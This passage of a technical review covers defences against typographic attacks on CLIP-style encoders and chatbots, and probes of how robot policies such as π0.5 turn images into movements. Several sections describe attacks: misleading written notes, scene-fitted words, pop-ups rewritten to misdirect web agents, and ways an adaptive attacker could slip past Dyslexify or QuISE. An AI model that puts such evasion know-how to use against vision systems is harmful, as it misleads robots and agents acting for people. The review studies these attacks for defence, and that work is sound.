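Suppose the length of a head's output averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and θ is 1. An image that produces a length of 2.3 does not trigger the gate, because it is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A length of 3.1 is 2.2 standard deviations above, so it triggers the gate.

With the gate, the loss on ViT-bigG/14 shrank to 0.4 points. Averaged over the five encoders, the clarity version's loss fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but protection also weakened, with accuracy on Disentangling falling from 82.4% to 76.8%. The attribution version lost only 0.4 points without a gate and 0.3 with one.

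The title calls the method label-free, which is true of the clarity ranking, but the gate needs labels because the researchers choose θ by measuring accuracy on pictures with misleading words. The gate also doesn't preserve the ability to read, because it switches the heads off for a warning sign just as it does for a misleading note, and leaves them on when there is little or nothing to read.

### Random directions instead of a dictionary

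In July, the same team had already published a version without a transcoder, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). This version draws random directions in each head's output space, 16 per dimension, and calculates the text attribution score of each. A head's score is the average over its directions and over 1,280 images with added text. The method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. This takes 8 to 46 seconds on one GPU, depending on the encoder.

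Liu and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which some random directions happen to lie close to a real concept. The averaging suggests a simpler explanation. For a random direction u, the rate is aⱼ(vⱼ − o)·u, where vⱼ is what token j offers and o is the head's whole output. Averaged over many random directions, the positive part of this is proportional to

aⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖

so it measures how much attention a patch gets and how far its content differs from the head's overall output. No direction has to match a concept. Liu and colleagues normalise each direction's score before averaging, so the formula describes their method only approximately.

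The simple method works at least as well as the others. It averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, 78.7% on Disentangling and 74.7% on PAINT, and 81.0% on clean pictures. Dyslexify, limited to the same small amount of data, reached 67.0%, 67.6% and 70.1% on the same three datasets. This comparison is fairer than the November one because the percentages are based on the same number of photographs for every method. The threshold made little difference as long as it wasn't too strict. In ViT-H/14, removing 24 or 15 heads gave about 76% on RTA-100, while removing four gave 66.5%.

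Similarly, in the November paper, ranking the heads in ViT-B/16 by attribution without a dictionary matched their measured effects better (a correlation of 0.65) than attribution through the transcoders (0.57). The transcoders did help the clarity score, which had a correlation of 0.71 when each head had its own encoder and 0.49 when all heads shared one. A developer who only wants to repair a vision encoder can skip the dictionary, but it is useful to an auditor who wants to see what each head responds to.

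### Suppressing features instead of heads

A head that reads text may also do other things, and removing the head removes those too. Joseph and colleagues instead suppressed individual SAE features at the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They picked the features whose average activation was higher, by at least a set amount, on pictures with added words than on the same pictures without them. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. This gave 495 of the dictionary's 49,152 features, and setting them to zero lowered the model's ImageNet score by 0.7 points.

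| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing features worked about as well as Defense-Prefix. The two methods are easy to combine because suppression changes the image side and Defense-Prefix changes the text side, but combining them clearly helped only on Disentangling. The table doesn't show whether features or heads are the better target, because Joseph and colleagues used a different encoder, which started out 10 points more accurate on RTA-100 than the encoders in the head experiments.

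By the last layer, the class token already contains information about the word, and the SAE has to separate it from everything else there. Removing attention heads blocks that information earlier. However, the patches also exchange information with each other, so some information about the word can still reach the class token through the remaining heads.

### Systems that use the patch tokens

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots such as LLaVA use the patch tokens, which still contain information about the written word. OpenVLA, the robot policy described earlier, also uses patch tokens. A developer could install an encoder repaired this way in either system and get almost no protection.

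The household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu attacked is a better candidate for the repair. It uses CLIP to compare part of the camera image with the name of the goal, and the repair protects that comparison. Iranmanesh and Liu cite the late-layer heads as the cause of the weakness, so a natural next experiment would be to repeat their sticker attack with those heads switched off.

For chatbots, Liu and colleagues set the entire output of the selected heads to zero for all tokens. Many chatbots' vision encoders have no class token, so in July the team chose the heads using the token in the top left corner instead. They tested seven open chatbots on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words. Each model's average accuracy rose, by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed for the two InternVL models, while a small Gemma 3 model gained the most, rising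 from 44.4% to 46.1%.

Liu and colleagues added a random control for Gemma 3 12B in November, using one random set of heads per difficulty level:

| Questions | No change | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

On the easy and medium questions, suppressing random heads worked as well as suppressing the selected ones, so locating the heads that read text made a measurable difference only on the hard questions. Qwen3-VL 8B gained more, about 2 points at each difficulty level, but the team reports no comparison with random heads for it.

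These small effects are not surprising, because a patch that shows part of a word contains those letters from the first layer on, and the language model can read them there even if no head gathers them into one token.

### Attackers who know about the repair

Neither Dyslexify nor the later versions have been tested against an attacker trying to get around them. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible, because written text is not differentiable and an attacker can't use gradients to adjust it. But an attacker could instead try variations and keep what succeeds, as did the automated search that designed road signs for GPT-4o and the language model that rewrote pop-ups for web agents. A tester could vary the wording, lettering, size and position of a note in the same way.

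Liu and colleagues name some variations that might work, including heavily warped text, handwriting and very low contrast. Against a gated defence, the attacker could also write faintly enough that no head crosses its threshold. But the heads would then pass on less of the word, which might weaken the attack.

An independent test suggests that Dyslexify is less effective against planned attacks. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, applied it to an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. On SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 89.0%. On SceneTAP, where an automated planner chooses words and positions that fit the scene, it rose only from 40.5% to 55.2%. The planner had no information about Dyslexify, so an attacker who knew about the defence might push accuracy below 55.2%.

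Even attacks that aren't designed to get around the defence sometimes succeed. With the July method in place, the five encoders still classified 13% to 23% of the RTA-100 images as the written word. An attacker who can put up several different notes has a fair chance that one works.

### Systems that have to read

In the Base encoder, Dyslexify cut word-recognition accuracy by more than half. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the repaired encoders only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading. A system that diagnoses skin lesions might qualify. An agent that works from screenshots and a robot that has to obey warning signs both need to read.

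One option is to keep both object recognition and text reading, and choose between them. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction with each picture and can represent either the object or the text on it. Instructing it to ignore the text made it more robust to misleading words. A developer with an ordinary CLIP model could get something similar by running it twice, with the text-reading heads on and then off, and flagging the picture for another check if the runs disagree about an object. The second run would roughly double the encoder's computation, and the developer would still need a way to decide which answer to trust.

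QuISE edits the picture instead of the model, so it also works on closed chatbots. The chatbot and a text detector locate any writing that might affect the answer. QuISE then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the writing in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the scene. If the chatbot gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture.

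Suppose a cup has a note on it that reads "phone", and the user asks what the object is. If two copies of the image each replace "phone" with a different unrelated word, the chatbot should answer "cup" for both, and that becomes the final answer. If the user instead asks what the note says, the two copies should produce different answers, so the chatbot's answer for the original image stands.

Across four chatbots, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading words had caused, and changed about 1% or less of the right answers to wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, it kept about 80% of the original score on questions that require reading, compared with 40% when it used only one edited copy and so couldn't check for agreement. Lu and colleagues didn't test QuISE against attackers who adapt to it. Such attackers could get past it with lettering that the detector misses but the chatbot can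 read, because QuISE returns the original answer when it can't locate the writing.

QuISE also runs the chatbot several times per question, which may be too slow for a robot arm in motion. It can't help when the question is about the writing and the writing is false. If someone has put a "water" label on a bottle of acid and the robot asks the chatbot what the label says, the two edited copies give different answers and QuISE keeps the original answer, "water".

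## Tracing what a robot policy does with what it sees

An auditor may find a reliable "cup" feature in a robot's vision encoder and still not know what makes the arm move. The robot may reach for the cup wherever the cup is, or it may recognise the kitchen and reach for the place where the cup stood in training. Both strategies work if the cup hasn't moved, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the scene, or information inside the policy, and observe how the arm moves.

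### From image tokens to movements

OpenVLA uses one language model both to process its inputs and to produce movements, while several newer VLA policies use separate networks for these tasks. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller transformer, the action expert, produces the movements. The action expert attends to PaliGemma's tokens at each of its 18 layers.

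The expert produces 50 short movements at a time by flow matching. It starts from random numbers ε and adjusts them in ten steps. In each step it computes a velocity v from the current numbers and from what it has read in PaliGemma. In simplified form, the finished movements are

a = ε + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)/10

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five policies that join these parts in different ways.

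| Policy | Parameters | Processes images and instruction | Produces movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | PaliGemma | Expert that reads PaliGemma's tokens at every layer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | DINOv2, SigLIP and Llama 2 | Small network that predicts eight movements directly from Llama 2's output |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Florence-Large | 24-layer transformer with flow matching |
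| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | SmolVLM2 | Expert whose layers alternate between reading SmolVLM2's tokens and reading its own action tokens |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | Eagle | 16-layer diffusion transformer whose layers alternate in a similar way |

In all of them, a later component can fail to use information that the encoder represents well. The image positions inside the policy can also hold information that never came from the encoder. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a feature in π0.5 that tracks the position of the robot's hand and is active mainly at unused image positions near the base of the robot. The policy receives joint angles as input, not hand coordinates, so it apparently computes the hand's position and stores it there. An auditor who examines only the encoder would miss this feature, and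 one who finds it at an image position might wrongly call it visual.

### Injecting the activations of another task

Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't show whether a policy follows an object or a location, because the two go together throughout the training data. They therefore replaced a large part of the computation at once:

1. The policy completes task A, and the researchers record its activations at certain layers at every time step.
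2. The policy starts task B, with B's instruction and B's scene.
3. At every time step, the researchers overwrite the activations at those layers with the ones from task A.
4. They compare the resulting movements with ordinary runs of A and B.

In π0.5, they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert for all 50 action tokens. Across all experiments, they ran more than 420,000 rollouts (task attempts), most of them on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. They included ACT, a policy without language input, as a control, but it isn't informative here because the injection had no effect on it at the place they chose.

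Their override measure uses the cosine between movement vectors. At time t,

Δₜ = cos(injected movement, A's movement) − cos(injected movement, B's movement)

A positive value means that the robot moves more as it did in task A. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties, and the main override rate leaves them out:

override = P(Δₜ > 0.05, given that |Δₜ| > 0.05)

Suppose 38 of 100 movements clearly match A, 2 clearly match B and 60 are ties. The override rate excludes ties, so it is 38/40, or 95%, although most of the movements fit both tasks about equally well. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the share of all cases with Δₜ above zero.

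| Policy | Episodes | Override without ties | Override with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column isn't strictly comparable with the one before it, because it comes from somewhat fewer episodes and uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the full movement vector. Still, a policy that favoured neither task would score about 50%, so X-VLA's near-perfect rate depends almost entirely on leaving out ties. Only π0.5 has a very high rate by both counts.

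SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one that injected into its action expert (78.6%) and one that injected into its vision-language model (25.6%). Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its layers alternate. But they also intervened more weakly on SmolVLA, replacing only what the MLP adds and leaving the rest of the residual stream intact, whereas in the other policies they replaced a layer's whole output. This difference may explain the gap between SmolVLA and π0.5 as much as the architecture does.

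### How much the injection reveals

The researchers overwrote the expert's activations at the end of its last layer, after it had finished reading from PaliGemma. This erased whatever the current image had contributed, so the recorded activations alone determined the velocities. The 99.6% therefore doesn't show that π0.5 ignores the scene in front of it.

Injecting the recorded velocities is close to playing back a recording of the arm. Suppose one number in A's recorded movement started as noise of 0.4 and ended at 1.0, so the velocities added 0.6. If the new run starts from noise of −0.2, it ends at 0.4, whatever the camera shows. If it starts from 0.4 again, it ends at exactly 1.0. Grant and colleagues confirm in an appendix that reusing the original noise reproduced A's movement exactly.

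Injecting a random vector of the same length at the same layers gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes. This control rules out that any large disturbance pushes the robot into task A, but a recording would also pass it.

The change of scene was also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. About 1,600 of the 1,968 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in one scene, so in most episodes the robot's instruction changed but the scene did not.

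The override rate also doesn't establish that the robot retraced A's path, because the rate was still 87.0% in one test where Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps of π0.5. A separate comparison of whole paths is more convincing. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot's path was closer to A's than to B's in 90.7% of 270 episodes. On long tasks the figure was 45.8%, but there were only 24 episodes, and the researchers suspect that differences in length distorted the result.

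Partial injection avoids some of these problems because the current scene still has some influence. The researchers mixed π0.5's live activations with recorded ones and ran 35 episodes at each injection strength.

| Share of recorded activations | Moved as in task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

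At equal strength, the recorded activations nearly always overrode the live ones. But this test compares two sets of activations near the output, so it doesn't show how π0.5 formed the live ones from the image.

Tests without any injection are better evidence that these policies depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects, where π0.5's success rates fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own runs on one long task, π0.5 failed all 25 attempts in one group of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. Changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the hand ended up.

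### The moved object on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained the policy on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. They swapped its activations between stacking two blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl.

| Condition | Did the block task when told to move the toy | Did the toy task when told to stack the blocks |
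|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vector | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures of the toy task, the arm reached for the toy but couldn't grip the soft material.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and let go. It grasped empty air, or the wrong block if one was there.

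They describe this as a test of whether the injected activations represent an object or a coordinate. It shows that the activations at the end of the expert hold coordinates, which is unsurprising for a layer that outputs movements. Without the injection, the same policy reached the moved object, so a visual feature somewhere in the policy must have influenced the arm, and the injection overwrote its effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that π0.5 normally fails to use objects' locations.

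Researchers could test whether π0.5 plans by location by injecting only at earlier layers of the expert, so that later layers could still process the new image. If the arm still went to the old position, the later layers would have failed to correct it despite having access to the new image. Grant and colleagues injected at only the second-to-last layer in simulation, and the robot almost never completed task B, but that left just one layer to make the correction.

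### Whether the fault lies after perception

Grant and colleagues conclude that perception is intact and the fault is in the later part that generates movements. They base this on linear probes of the policy's activations, which reach over 99% accuracy.

Those probes don't test whether the policy perceives the object. For π0.5, the 99.3% is the probe's accuracy at identifying which kind of prompt the policy received. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, probes identified the task with 97.7% to 100% accuracy. A probe could do this from the instruction or the general look of the scene, without any information about where the cup is. The closest measurement of perception for π0.5 comes from a probe that predicts the state of the robot and its surroundings from the expert's activations, and it explained only 45% of the variance. That result can't support the claim that the activations contain all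 the information about the scene, though it doesn't prove that any is missing.

The paper mentions a rival explanation from Suning Huang and colleagues, who saw a retrained π0.5 fail in the same way on a real robot and blamed changes in the vision encoder during retraining. The 99% figure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would be to train a probe to predict the object's coordinates from the encoder's patch tokens, using scenes with the object in many places, and then apply it to positions where the robot fails. If the probe still gave the right coordinates and the arm went elsewhere, the fault would lie after the encoder. Researchers could also put the original encoder's tokens into the retrained policy, though its later layers may no longer be compatible with them.

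In another experiment, π0.5 completed 6% of the tasks in LIBERO-Goal when given an empty instruction. Injecting PaliGemma's activations from a successful run raised this to 80%. Grant and colleagues treat this as evidence that visual context dominates. But PaliGemma had processed the correct instruction in the successful run, so its activations contained information about the goal as well as the image.

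The evidence on instructions is cleaner. Researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and added a single direction to PaliGemma's activations at the instruction's positions. With the direction for the chosen task, π0.5 completed that task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction and 139 of 150 for the real instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not in OpenVLA-OFT. These results locate the goal, one input to the movement, in the vision-language model of four policies. Nobody has done the equivalent for the position of a seen object in all these policies.

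### Good reconstructions and failed tasks

To find the features behind a movement, researchers often train an SAE on the policy's activations. As with encoders, a high R² doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary, and in a robot the failure is easy to see. Grant and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions while the robot worked. They either encoded each action token separately or encoded the average of the tokens and used that one reconstruction at every position.

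| Policy | Success without an SAE | Own code for each token | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, the averaged version had an R² above 0.95 but still made the policy fail. The 50 action tokens represent 50 successive movements, and giving them all the same vector removes the difference between approaching a cup and lifting it. The R² probably measures how well the SAE rebuilds the average, not the separate movements the robot has to make.

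X-VLA did better with averaging, so no single rule fits every policy. Writing the result back differently, by keeping the original activations and adding only the SAE's edit, eliminated the collapse in the three policies the researchers tried, which did not include π0.5. That method is safer for steering, but it keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, so a policy's success is then little evidence of the dictionary's quality.

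*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast without averaging. With an SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance at layer 16 of OpenVLA, success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA rounds its outputs to fixed steps, so a small error can result in the wrong step, and the errors build up as the robot moves. In π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

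A more relevant measure would weight each error by its effect on the movement. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* does this with

cost(e) = mean of (e · g)²

where e is the reconstruction error and g is the gradient, which gives the change in the probability of the recorded movement when an activation changes slightly. An error of length 0.1 along a direction with a gradient of 5 costs 0.25. An error of the same length along a direction with no effect on the movement costs nothing. SAEs and similar dictionaries trained with this weighting had a lower R² but preserved the probabilities of the recorded movements better.

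### Changing speed and height

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) were the first to steer VLA policies by changing their internal activations. They took the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream and looked up which words in the model's vocabulary it favours. They then grouped neurons that favoured words such as "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a fixed value.

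In OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, the "fast" groups produced movements about 28% larger on average than the "slow" groups did. That comparison doesn't show whether either group differed from the normal speed. The effects varied a lot between settings, and the smallest was slightly in the wrong direction.

They then steered π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a UR5 arm, with ten runs per setting. They had trained the policy on demonstrations at different heights and speeds. Steering toward "low" produced the lowest paths and steering toward "slow" produced the smallest movements, while "high" and "fast" gave results similar to the unsteered robot's. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, and they calculated what the steered policy would have done at each moment. The "slow" result therefore doesn't show how a steered arm would behave over a whole task.

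Jin and colleagues used SAE features in π0.5's action expert to change how high a robot lifted a bowl in two LIBERO tasks. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher in the first task, and multiplying another raised it 7.2 cm higher in the second. The robot completed all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second. But the first feature came from a random sample, so its effect isn't evidence that their method for choosing features works.

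### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues mark the moments when the robot's hand changes course, group similar moments into events such as a grasp or a release, and rank SAE features by how sharply their activation changes around those events. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time, in LIBERO. The table gives the average success rates, with a range where they tested several layers.

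| Part of the policy | No edit | Event features set to zero | Random features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | about 97% | 94.2%–96.0% | 95.8%–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0%–15.2% | 73.0%–95.7% |

The ranking clearly finds features that OpenVLA needs. It doesn't show that they represent particular events, because removing them hurt other tasks about as much as the tasks they came from. In the action expert, removing features that were simply very active did at least as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones.

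The PaliGemma row matters most for tracing vision. Image information passes through PaliGemma, yet removing any one feature there hardly affected the robot. The policy may represent the same information in several features, or the important features may not have ranked highly. An auditor who removes a single visual feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the policy ignores the concept it represents.

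### Changing which object the robot picks

Choosing a different object is closer to a visual decision than moving more slowly is. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and steered individual features in LIBERO. Grant and colleagues report that features from π0.5 also steered the choice of object on a real DROID robot, a standard arm setup that many laboratories share, but they don't give a success rate. The instruction was empty in that test, so no request competed with the steering.

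Most of the features Swann and colleagues found looked unsuitable for steering. The researchers labelled a sample by hand as either general, such as a feature that fires whenever the robot grasps something, or memorised, meaning tied to particular demonstrations. They then used a classifier to sort the rest. In one layer of PaliGemma, they counted 32 general features out of 2,044 after training on LIBERO, and 104 out of 2,046 after training on the larger DROID dataset. Across four layers, the general share was 2.6% for LIBERO and 10.8% for DROID.

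These shares may understate what the policy has learned, because the main dictionaries averaged all the image and text tokens at each moment. An average over a whole scene can easily identify a particular demonstration, but a feature for one small object may disappear in it.

Other attempts on real robots had mixed results. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues studied whether linear methods can separate features relevant to action in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Grant and colleagues credit them with changing how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose on DROID hardware. Jin and colleagues had a Mobile ALOHA robot approach either red or yellow chips. They could change how close the hand came to the requested colour by scaling features in the action expert, but they couldn't reliably control which colour it approached.

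*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports the clearest success rates, for an open policy called MolmoAct2. The researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket and edited the features of the word for that object to try to make the robot choose another. They compared ordinary SAE features with blocks of three coordinates, each of which can represent a curved set of activations as one feature.

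| Outcome in 60 trials | SAE features | Three-coordinate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Grasped it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Put it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |

They moved the objects and the basket between trials, so the robot couldn't succeed by repeating one path. The experiment shows that the policy can find a newly chosen object by sight, but because the intervention changed a word, the experiment doesn't show which visual features the policy uses.

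### From one visual feature to a movement

None of these studies follows a single feature from the vision encoder to the movement of the arm. A second experiment on MolmoAct2 comes closest. Two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers edited 63 tokens from the external camera at layer 7 of the model to try to make the robot reach for the wrong one.

They first replaced the tokens' whole activations with those from a run aimed at the other object, which redirected the reach. They then searched for the smallest set of features that had the same effect and tested it on new episodes. On average, 36 SAE features reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and about 20 blocks reproduced 84.6%. At layer 23, close to the output, a single block reproduced 99.7%.

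This establishes that information on the image tokens affects where the robot plans to go. Three things separate it from a full trace:

- The edit begins inside the language model, after the encoder and the projector.
- It needs dozens of features, which a search selected for their effect and not for their meaning.
- The researchers measured only the first planned movements. Once the arm moves, the object appears in different patches, and the edit would have to follow it.

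*Beyond Task Success* (2026) trains separate SAEs on the visual and action activations of several policies, including some that also predict future images. The resulting features could serve as the two ends of a trace from what a policy sees to what it does. But a visual feature and an action feature can be active at the same moments without one causing the other, so connecting them still requires an intervention.

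A direct test could start with an encoder feature for "cup" that has passed the earlier checks. The researcher would remove it only from the patches that show the cup and measure how far the planned hand position shifts. Removing an unrelated feature of equal strength would provide the baseline. Next, the researcher would restore the normal activations at a few positions inside the language model and see whether the planned movement recovers. Restoring a whole layer would prove little, for the same reason that overwriting the last layer of π0.5 proved little. Finally, the researcher would let the robot act with the cup in places it never occupied in training.

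All the internal experiments above used robot arms, so they don't establish how screen-reading agents or driving systems use their visual features. The earlier tests with pop-ups and roadside signs measured behaviour but didn't trace it through the model. The same kind of intervention would suit both systems. In a screen agent, researchers could remove the features that represent one button's label and record where the agent clicks, which takes far fewer resources than running an arm. They could test a driving system in a simulator, where nobody is at risk, by removing the features that represent a pedestrian and checking whether the braking command weakens.
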